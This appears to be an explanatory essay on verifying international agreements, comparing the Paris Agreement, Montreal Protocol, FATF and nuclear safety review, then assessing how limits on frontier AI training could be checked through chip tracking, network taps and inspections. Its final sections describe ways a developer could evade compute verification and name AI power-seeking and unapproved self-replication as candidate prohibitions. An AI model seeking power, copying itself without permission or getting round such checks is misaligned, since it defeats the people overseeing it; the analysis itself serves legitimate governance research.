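Measurements of the air provide a separate check. Satellites can detect large methane leaks and the plumes of some big power stations. Ground stations record concentrations of gases, and scientists use weather models to estimate where the gases came from. Britain compares its inventory with such estimates every year. The estimates suggested that Britain was overstating its emissions of one refrigerant, HFC-134a, and officials revised their assumptions. A more serious discrepancy concerned HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that factories release while making another refrigerant. China and India had reported eliminating nearly all of their HFC-23 emissions, yet measurements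 showed global emissions of the gas at a record high in 2018.

Measurements can also reveal errors that a check against the reporting rules would miss. In 2019, scientists from Canada's environment ministry published results from research flights over the country's oil sands. They estimated that greenhouse gas emissions from the surface mines were 64 per cent higher than the companies had reported, even though the companies had used the recommended methods.

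These methods work less well for carbon dioxide from land. Forests absorb and release huge amounts of it, and governments and researchers disagree about how much of the absorption to count as human action. Even a large city raises the carbon dioxide concentration in the air above it by only a few parts per million, against a background of more than 420. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) puts global emissions of all greenhouse gases in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, give or take 5.5 billion. That uncertainty is about 9 per cent, while current pledges would cut emissions by only 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. But some errors recur every year, so the trend is more certain than the level.

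The Paris Agreement is almost the reverse of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons outright but whose violations are hard to detect. Governments can often see that another country has missed its Paris target, but missing it breaks no binding rule.

### Does review change behaviour?

*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which 195 students at a German university played a game in groups of five. Each player had five black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Every chip given to the group paid each of the five members €0.05. If the group gave 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a "catastrophe" cost each player €20. Above 50, the chance of catastrophe fell steadily, to zero at 100. Each player also had a fund of €19, which could cover the loss but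 not buy chips.

Once a group has passed 50 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, which is worth €0.40 to each player in addition to the €0.05. A red chip therefore costs its owner €1 and returns only €0.45 to them, although it is worth €2.25 to the group. Each player would finish with €24 if everyone gave everything, but with €14.50 if everyone followed self-interest.

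Each group first set a target equal to the median of its members' proposals. Each player then pledged an amount and contributed in two rounds. Targets and pledges were public but not binding. Ten groups played without a review. In the others, players graded one another from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient") once, either after the pledges, between the two rounds, or after the second round. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

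| Timing of review | Targets | Pledges | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pledges | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Between rounds | No significant difference | Higher | No significant difference |
| After both rounds | Higher | Higher | 19% higher, but p = 0.112 |

These comparisons are with the groups that had no review. A review after both rounds could affect play only because players knew it was coming. In that version the average chance of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 per cent. A p-value of 0.112 means that a difference at least this large would appear about one time in nine if review had no effect. With only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect on contributions. It gives firmer evidence that review raises targets and pledges, though some of the differences in pledges were only weakly significant.

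The statistical analysis suggests that the effect of review shrinks from targets to pledges to contributions. Players who expected a review after both rounds proposed targets about 13 chips higher. Each extra chip in the group's target was associated with 0.21 more chips pledged per player, and each extra chip pledged was associated with 0.31 more given. Multiplying the three figures gives less than one additional chip per player, out of 20. Higher pledges also led players to expect more from the others, and players with higher expectations gave more.

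When players graded one another before contributing, they gave better grades to those who pledged more. After both rounds, players who had pledged more got worse grades for the same contribution, presumably because their pledges had raised hopes. But a few players who gave almost nothing could undo a group's efforts, whatever grades they received. In the six groups that gave 50 chips or fewer, an average of 1.66 players per group had contributed five or fewer in the first round, compared with 0.09 in the 11 groups that gave at least 75. The cooperative players then gave less in the second round.

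Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm, and they recommend combining it with other measures. Paris might work better than their game because the students played for real stakes only once, while governments meet every year and also have to answer to voters, courts and campaigners at home, who matter a great deal in Simmons's account of human rights treaties. But it might also work worse, because the students knew exactly what everyone had given and only five of them played together.

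A later, more encouraging experiment tested a simplified version of Harstad's model from *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018), in which each party names its own contribution and the pledges take effect only if the parties accept the whole set. In theory, this should help only if players are uncertain about future payoffs. In the laboratory it helped with or without uncertainty, and the improvement lasted longer without it, probably because cooperative players could make a generous offer without risk and see whether the others matched it. Paris lacks this safeguard, because no country can reject another's pledge or make its own conditional on the others' acceptance. In another experiment, groups that negotiated a single common commitment cooperated more than groups that bargained over separate ones, which supports Kyoto's approach, at least among countries that stay in the agreement.

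### The record since Paris

Most governments report. Transparency Partnership's *Topic 1.1. Transparency Outlook* counts 130 first-round transparency reports, 88 of them from developing countries, and 50 completed expert reviews by the end of 2025. Questioning by other governments has been much slower. In July 2026, the compliance committee calculated that 108 parties would still have to answer questions about their first reports after the November session, which was only weeks before the second reports were due.

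Projected warming by 2100 has fallen since 2015, although not steadily:

| Date of projection | If governments keep their pledges | On current policies |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2015 | – | about 4°C |
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

The figure for 2015 comes from Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Other estimates for that time are closer to 3 to 3.5°C, which would make the improvement much smaller. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), and those for 2026 come from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), a news report on UNEP's latest assessment.

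Emissions have not begun a clear decline. They grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The 2025 total was about the same as in 2024. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes while 124 others added 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP now considers it impossible to keep warming below 1.5°C throughout the century. The most ambitious path it still considers possible requires a 45 per cent cut in emissions by 2035, with warming peaking at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Even if governments kept all their pledges, including those that depend on conditions such as foreign aid, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above that path and 6 billion tonnes above one that stays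 below 2°C.

The United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021, and left again in January 2026 without penalty. UNEP had estimated that the second withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to projected warming, which may explain part of the rise in the 2026 projection based on pledges. Outside scrutiny of American emissions continued despite the withdrawal. *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, an Inside Climate News article reposted on e-mc2.gr, quotes UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, as saying that the US government had asked for its data to be removed from the 2025 report. She called this "obviously impossible."

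UNEP believes the Paris Agreement played a key role in lowering warming projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). The Agreement may well have led some governments to adopt climate laws and given investors more confidence in clean energy. But pledge-based projections fell by about 0.3°C between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports, and 0.1°C of that came from changes in UNEP's methods rather than real improvement.

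Solar and wind power have also grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts made when the Paris Agreement was signed. German subsidies and Chinese manufacturing had been lowering the price of solar panels for years before 2015, and governments now install them partly because they are cheap. Barrett and Dannenberg pointed out in 2016 that nobody could ever observe what emissions would have been without the Agreement.

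## What peer review achieves with and without penalties

The Paris Agreement gives outsiders no right to enter a power station and sets no penalty for a missed target. Governments have often accepted inspection without penalties or penalties without inspection, though debates about verification often treat the two together. Inspectors may find a violation that carries no penalty, and a government may lose trade or aid because of figures it reported itself.

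The table sorts some agreements by whether outsiders can visit and check, and whether failure to comply can lead to penalties beyond criticism, such as lost trade, credit or aid.

| | Criticism only | Penalty possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can visit and check** | Antarctic Treaty; prison visits under the torture convention's protocol | IAEA safeguards; Financial Action Task Force |
| **Outsiders rely mainly on reports** | Convention on Nuclear Safety; Paris Agreement; UN human rights reviews | Montreal Protocol; World Trade Organization |

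The Antarctic Treaty sets no penalty for a country that observers catch breaking the rules. Few governments have seen much to gain from putting weapons in Antarctica, so the observers' visits mainly reassure governments that others are complying. Inspectors who visit prisons also cannot penalise a government, though they can embarrass it.

Countries under IAEA inspection face a stronger threat of penalties, because the agency's board can report violations to the UN Security Council. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006 after such a report. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a penalty, so the threat is weaker against a country allied with one of them.

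The World Trade Organization (WTO) has penalties but does not send inspectors to customs houses. Exporters who lose sales complain to their own government, which can bring a case and may eventually raise tariffs in return. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* attributes this system to reciprocity, since WTO members exchange trade concessions.

Where governments have only reports and criticism, they depend on persuasion, technical help and publicity.

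### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones. Each country reports its production, imports and exports every year, but no inspectors check the factories.

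The parties tied funding and trade to these reports. A Multilateral Fund, financed by rich countries, pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals and pays for the offices that collect the data. Members may not trade CFCs with countries outside the Montreal Protocol, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. Every UN member eventually joined. A country that left would have faced the same trade restrictions, whereas Canada could escape the Kyoto Protocol's penalty by leaving.

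In 1995 Russia announced that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. The other parties restricted its CFC exports and tied financial help to its progress. Donors then paid Russia to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000. Because the restrictions and the money came together, it is hard to say which did more to end production.

A harder test came in 2018, when atmospheric scientists reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. Governments had reported almost no production. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, then looked for the source. Two stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, recorded a spike in CFC-11 whenever polluted air blew over them, and the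 spikes grew after 2012. Stations outside Asia recorded signals consistent with falling emissions nearby. The researchers used models of how wind carries gases to trace the spikes to the regions upwind.

Annual emissions from eastern China rose by about 7,000 tonnes between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, this was 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* says the rise probably came from new production, but that the measurements could not show which industry was responsible. Journalists and an environmental group had already reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using the gas. Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions from the region had returned to their pre-2013 level.

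The parties imposed no penalty on China. As far as anyone has shown, private firms broke the ban to save money, and the government had little reason to protect them. The government had also accepted $150 million from the Fund to close its CFC factories, so it had its reputation and future support to consider.

Self-reporting had not revealed the violation. Scientists found it because CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere for decades and two monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Even so, they traced the illegal emissions only several years after they began, and the source of much of the global rise remained unknown. The Conversation (2019) points to gaps in the monitoring network, and a similar factory in a region without a station might have gone undetected for much longer.

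### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the Group of Seven industrial countries set up in 1989, issues non-binding recommendations on how to stop criminals and terrorists from using banks. No instrument can measure money laundering from outside a country, so the FATF sends people. In a "mutual evaluation", a team of experts from other governments and international bodies reads a country's laws, then visits to question officials, police and bankers. The team can ask how many launderers the country has convicted, but it cannot search bank accounts at will. It then drafts a report, which FATF members debate before publication.

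For its first 11 years FATF relied on peer pressure, and its members rejected a public blacklist. They began naming countries in 2000. The current grey list covers countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses. For the worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea, members call for restrictions on financial dealings. Grey-listing doesn't itself restrict transactions, but a bank in New York that handles payments for a grey-listed country may expect more checks and a greater risk of fines, and may charge more or drop the business. This gives the listed country's government a reason to change its laws.

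Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls this "market enforcement". Morse found that international banks moved resources away from listed countries. The estimated fall in cross-border bank lending was about 14 per cent. Morse also found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism.

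That estimate is fragile. It rests on 656 quarterly observations from ten countries, because many others lacked data on inflation, debt and other control variables. When later researchers dropped the controls and used 2,680 observations from many more countries, the fall shrank to under 3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no consistent harm to foreign investment or World Bank aid. One likely reason is that banks buy detailed information on individual clients, which is more informative than a list of countries.

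In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) tried to isolate the effect of grey-listing itself. Banks can read a country's evaluation before the list comes out, so comparing the years before and after may understate the list's effect. They therefore examined money flows immediately before and after publication, and separately compared longer periods, controlling for many economic conditions. Grey-listing reduced inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $650 million to $1.3 billion for a country that produces $50 billion a quarter. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

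The financial effect of listing therefore remains disputed, but the threat of it can work even if the real loss is small, because governments act on the loss they expect and officials widely believe that listing is expensive. Morse's evidence on terrorist-financing laws directly concerns how governments respond to that threat.

It is less clear whether the new laws reduce crime. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results concern financial pressure, not the amount of money laundering. Political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as suspicious-looking customers and wrote to thousands of firms that set up companies. Many of these firms, including some in the United States, one of FATF's strongest supporters, offered to set up anonymous companies, which breaches the international standards. In its current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, FATF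 gives more weight to whether rules work in practice.

A penalty can also lead governments to adopt bad policies. According to Just Security, the African research group Civic Advisory Hub argues that grey-listing causes overreaction more often than real reform. For instance, governments have imposed heavy rules on charities, which can meet an evaluator's formal requirements while making it harder for honest groups to receive money.

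### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl spread radioactive material across Europe. Eight years later, governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers civilian nuclear power plants on land. Every three years, each country in the Convention writes a report on its plants, laws and regulator, and the others send it written questions. The country then presents its report and answers the questions in a small group at a meeting in Vienna. The group records good practices and problems to address by the next meeting. The discussions are confidential, and the Convention has no compulsory inspections or penalties.

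So a dangerous technology has one of the weakest checking systems in the table. One explanation is that a government has little to gain from an unsafe reactor, since its own people would usually suffer first from an accident. But upgrades cost money and an accident may never happen, so governments and companies can still be tempted to delay upgrading.

Japan's experience showed the limits of this system. The Convention requires countries to effectively separate their nuclear regulator from any body that promotes nuclear power. Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and several rounds of review did not change this. In 2008 the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but it had prepared for only about 6. It did not give the regulator that estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami wrecked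 the plant. Foreign officials reading Japan's report could question the regulator's independence but had no way to find a calculation that the regulator itself had not seen. Japan created an independent regulator in 2012.

After the accident, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention to require that new plants be designed to prevent lasting contamination outside the site and that older plants be upgraded towards the same goal. The United States and Russia were among the opponents. In 2015 the parties adopted the aim in a non-binding declaration instead.

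The European Union obtained more from some of the same governments because it could withhold membership. When Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia applied to join, the EU required them to close their riskiest Soviet-designed reactors and helped pay for the closures. All three closed the reactors, despite strong domestic opposition. The comparison is imperfect, because EU membership was an unusually large incentive and the EU asked for specific closures. But these governments were already parties to the Convention, and peer review alone had not led them to shut the plants.

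### Management or enforcement

Two groups of scholars drew opposite lessons from cases like these. The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in "On Compliance" (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that governments generally keep the treaties they sign. Governments negotiate terms they can accept, and officials then follow the rules without constantly reconsidering whether to cheat. When a state falls short, the usual causes are unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that large changes take. The Chayeses argued that sanctions do little about these causes and that governments rarely agree to impose them. They thought clearer rules, open reporting, technical help and a way to settle disputes would help more.

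The early years of the Montreal Protocol strongly support this view. Many developing countries failed to send complete data, mostly because their ministries had no staff to collect it. Reporting improved once the Fund paid for the staff. The ABM Treaty was ambiguous about how far a country could modernise existing radars, and Moscow complained that American upgrades to early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain broke the treaty.

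Political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996). They accepted that compliance was high, but thought this often meant a treaty required little of states. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty can bring larger benefits, but it makes cheating more tempting, so it needs a larger penalty.

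Suppose a government loses d²/10 by cutting pollution by d per cent, and would lose 10 in reputation by breaking a promise to make the cut. It would lose only 2.5 from a 5 per cent cut, so it would make that cut. It would lose 10 from a 10 per cent cut, the same as from breaking its promise, and 40 from a 20 per cent cut, which would make breaking its promise the better choice. Negotiators who know this will settle for 10 per cent or less unless they can agree on a stronger penalty. An observer who looked only at signed treaties would then find perfect compliance and no penalties, and might wrongly conclude that a 20 per cent cut would need none either.

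Downs and colleagues pointed to trade, where governments made deeper commitments and also built stronger enforcement. Arms control has many shallow treaties with good compliance, including the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences.

Evidence from oil tankers supports both groups. Ronald Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) compared two rules meant to stop crews from dumping oily water at sea. One limited how much oil a ship could discharge, and many crews ignored it because nobody was watching. The other required equipment that made dumping unnecessary, and nearly all the tankers it covered complied. The equipment rule was designed to make violations visible, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. But port authorities could also detain a ship without the equipment, and insurers could refuse to cover it.

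The Montreal Protocol does not clearly support either side. Its cuts became deep, and its parties mostly responded to failures with money and advice, but the threat of trade restrictions remained. The cuts may never have been very costly. American officials had estimated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, because fewer people would develop skin cancer. However, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* disputes the common story that substitutes were already available, finding that research on them increased after the Protocol. If so, the commitment was deeper when governments made it than it looked in hindsight, and the agreement itself helped to lower the cost.

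### What 224 studies found

In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a Canadian scholar of global health law, published a review of research on treaties in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), limited the review to quantitative evaluations that had countries as their subjects, concerned international law, and measured that law's effects. The protocol covered health and the social conditions that affect it, defined broadly enough to include war, trade, pollution and human rights.

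The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, explained in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine statistically. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise what the combined results showed:

| Field or provision | Result |
|---|---|
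| Trade and finance | Consistent intended effects |
| Environment, human rights, humanitarian, maritime, security | No measurable overall effect in any of the five |
| Enforcement, outside trade and finance | The only design choice linked to potentially better results |
| Complaints, oversight, transparency, outside trade and finance | No link to better results |

Enforcement here included financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies. Treaties' effects also appeared larger when studies measured them from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal process that follows. They conclude that, without enforcement, future treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort."

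This supports Downs and colleagues on penalties and counts against the expectation that reporting changes conduct by itself. But the result depends on combining treaties with very different aims. The studies measured outcomes as different as torture, pollution and child labour, so the team converted their results to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is usually an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. If a treaty reduces pollution by 2 per cent, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, Z is 2. With four times as much data, the standard error would fall to about 0.5 and Z would rise to about 4, even though the reduction was the same. An average of Z-statistics is therefore a better guide to how consistently studies find an effect than to how large the effect is.

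Hoffman and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty in their protocol. They planned to combine a broad range of treaties and outcomes, expected the results to vary substantially, and intended to look for reasons. Such an analysis can adjust for recorded differences between treaties, but it faces the same selection problem as the human rights studies. Governments may accept enforcement mainly where they already expect to comply, or reserve it for the hardest problems.

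Finding no link for transparency also does not prove that transparency has no effect. The category is broad enough to include both an annual form nobody reads and a process in which experts question officials in public. Creamer and Simmons, who studied torture reporting specifically, did find an effect. *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties* also warns that the headline results of large statistical studies hide more complicated findings, and that the studies' methods are controversial. Case studies tend to report more favourable results, though researchers may choose cases where something happened.

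The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out New START and other bilateral agreements with some of the strongest inspections. It also could not test the FATF model as a treaty design, because FATF's recommendations are not a treaty and banks apply much of the pressure without a treaty requiring it.

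## Which limits on AI can be checked

Limits on AI are easiest to check when they apply to computing hardware. Building an advanced model takes data, algorithms and the processing power of specialised chips. Anyone who has the data or algorithms can copy them in minutes and send them abroad, but chips have to come from a factory, and the clusters that developers use for large training runs are hard to hide.

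### Why proposals start with chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect large amounts of it, governments can withhold it through export controls, and operators can count the operations it performs. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, reports that the compute needed to train the most advanced models had roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

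Very few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Because there are so few suppliers, governments could track each new chip from the factory to the data centre.

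Limits on AI research are harder to check because research leaves much less evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two 2024 models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Eight H100s fit in one server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips. Until then, verifiers would depend mostly on whistleblowers and interviews. Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers through a scheme modelled on that of a US financial regulator, which has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which is few enough to interview.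 But interviews will reveal less as AI systems, which are easy to copy and hard to find, do more of the research.

### Five families of agreement

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues rated how far states could verify five families of AI agreement, both at that time and after five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | At the time | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
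| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Joint international project | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to a computing emergency | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a state that gives away chips or knowledge must accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them. Joint projects are easier, since they usually give their members enough information to see how the shared resources are being used.

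The rating for data centres changes most, from no to yes. The method behind that change starts with a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from code or data. The string does not reveal the data, but altered data would no longer match it. Security features in the chips, or devices on the network, would produce these strings while the data centre ran. The operator would later send the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that both governments had helped to build and secure. Computers there would check that the originals matched the strings, run agreed tests on them, and release only the results. An inspector could learn that a training run had stayed under its limit without seeing the model, which would reduce the security risk of giving inspectors access.

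Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Verification still depends on governments being willing to install the equipment and knowing where the chips are, because a commitment made in one building is not evidence of what happens in another. Harack and colleagues propose using satellites and intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites.

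### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the checking of declared computing from the search for undeclared computing. For declared work, a verifier has to confirm that a model came from the stated training run and has the required properties. The verifier must also account for all the computing at known data centres and establish that nobody is running a hidden one. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks:

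| Layer | How it would work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of what they run | Unsolved technical problems; some existing chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices help to estimate total computation; trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
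| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | More adversarial; other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

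They describe the layers as largely independent, so that one can catch what another misses. If each layer independently had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it only about 5 per cent of the time. But network taps and power meters work only where someone has installed them, and inspectors would not receive logs from chips in a secret data centre. If only the three layers that rely on people could catch a violation there, all three would miss it about 22 per cent of the time. Those three might also fail together, since a government that can frighten its engineers out of reporting a violation can probably coach them for interviews too.

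*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum, groups the methods differently, into three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It also examines how governments can turn broad aims for AI into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, the aim "models must be safe" could become the claim "this model passed these tests before release." The paper cautions that the methods vary in maturity and that Washington and Beijing would need further research and testing to find arrangements both could accept.

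### What is still missing

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least ready. Governments can already use cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring and physical inspection, but nobody has a working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter that counts operations on the chip. Ansari quotes an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The total of five and a half to eight years is longer than Harack and colleagues allowed, although they expect devices outside the chip to be much quicker and think engineers might deploy some within months.

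Progress on those external devices has been uneven. If a verifier repeated a declared computation and got a slightly different answer, the operator could blame random noise in the chips, and could even hide messages in the differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier can exactly reproduce the results of current software for running models, provided the verifier knows certain details of the set-up. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster, but does not cover undeclared clusters. Power meters look less promising, since *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation an operator could leave undeclared.

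Software that classifies workloads has a similar weakness. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy at recognising AI training in cooperative conditions, but Kimpson and colleagues note that such software becomes less accurate when an operator disguises the work. The rules that governments have adopted do not use such tools to check compliance. The European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies to report their own computing figures.

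### The same capability with fewer chips

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in practice. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in that time therefore takes about 29,000 chips. The same arithmetic gives a sense of the thresholds that governments and campaigners have chosen:

| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | Chips needed for 100 days |
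|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues | 290 |
| 10²⁵ | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ | US reporting rule, revoked in January 2025 | 29,000 |
| 10²⁷ | Bans in two other proposals | 290,000 |

A site with 29,000 such chips would draw about 29 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, largely because their cooling towers look out of place on fairly small buildings. In the analysis they rely on, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better than researchers using public images. A government could also deliberately make a site harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

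Now suppose better algorithms reach the same capability with a quarter of the computation. About 7,200 chips, drawing about 7 megawatts, are then enough. If the threshold stays at 10²⁶, a developer can openly build the kind of model it was meant to cover, and even a perfect inspection system will find no violation. Baker and colleagues accept this limitation, noting that verifying a technical rule does not show whether the rule serves its purpose.

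The parties could lower the threshold to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cover the model again. But a violation could then take place at a site too small for satellites to find reliably. A lower threshold also covers more lawful users. One estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. Gains in efficiency therefore make a fixed threshold less relevant, but lowering it makes it harder to enforce. A duty to declare large training runs, such as the one Daley imagined in War on the Rocks, has the same problem.

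A developer who can wait could cheat without better algorithms. At the same speed, 9,000 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 320 days. A developer could also start from a finished model. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new task, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that means fewer than 290 chips running for 100 days.

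Tracking every chip from the factory would reduce the need for satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could keep tracking new chips and monitoring declared sites even as the threshold fell. They expect the search for existing hidden chips to fail first. Of about 20 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, enough for more than 30 clusters of 29,000 chips. Many of these chips are probably in small, ordinary businesses, though. Tracking may be harder to start later. Ansari warns that it depends on a few companies dominating chip production, and that China is investing heavily to end its reliance on them.

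### What outsiders could see of the proposed red lines

Chips are used to build AI, but many of the prohibitions campaigners want concern how people use it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025, urged governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, gives examples of possible prohibitions. These examples can be sorted by what an outsider could observe, though some would fit in more than one row.

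| Outsiders could observe | Suggested prohibitions | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| An object | Mass surveillance in public places; lethal autonomous weapons | Whether software identifies the people on camera or chooses the targets |
| A process | Running critical infrastructure without human oversight; social scoring; helping to make biological weapons; self-replication without approval | What happens between inspections or in systems nobody declared |
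| An intention | Unduly seeking power | Why a system acquired money, access or computing |
| Only the aftermath | Impersonating people; sexual abuse images of children | Often who made the material, and with which system |

Almost nothing on the list is as easy to observe as a missile silo. Cameras and drones are visible, but both have lawful uses, and the prohibited part is software that an operator can change without altering the equipment. Social scoring may be easier to detect, because if a government denies some citizens loans or train tickets because of their scores, millions of people will know.

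The essay treats power-seeking as hard to define. An AI system that requests more computing power to finish a task may be doing exactly what its user wants. The essay suggests prohibiting something observable instead, such as actions that leave the system substantially more able to achieve goals in future. The prohibition would then depend less on what the system intends and more on what it does, but it would also cover a great deal of harmless work. Self-replication is easier to define, since a system either copied itself without permission or did not.

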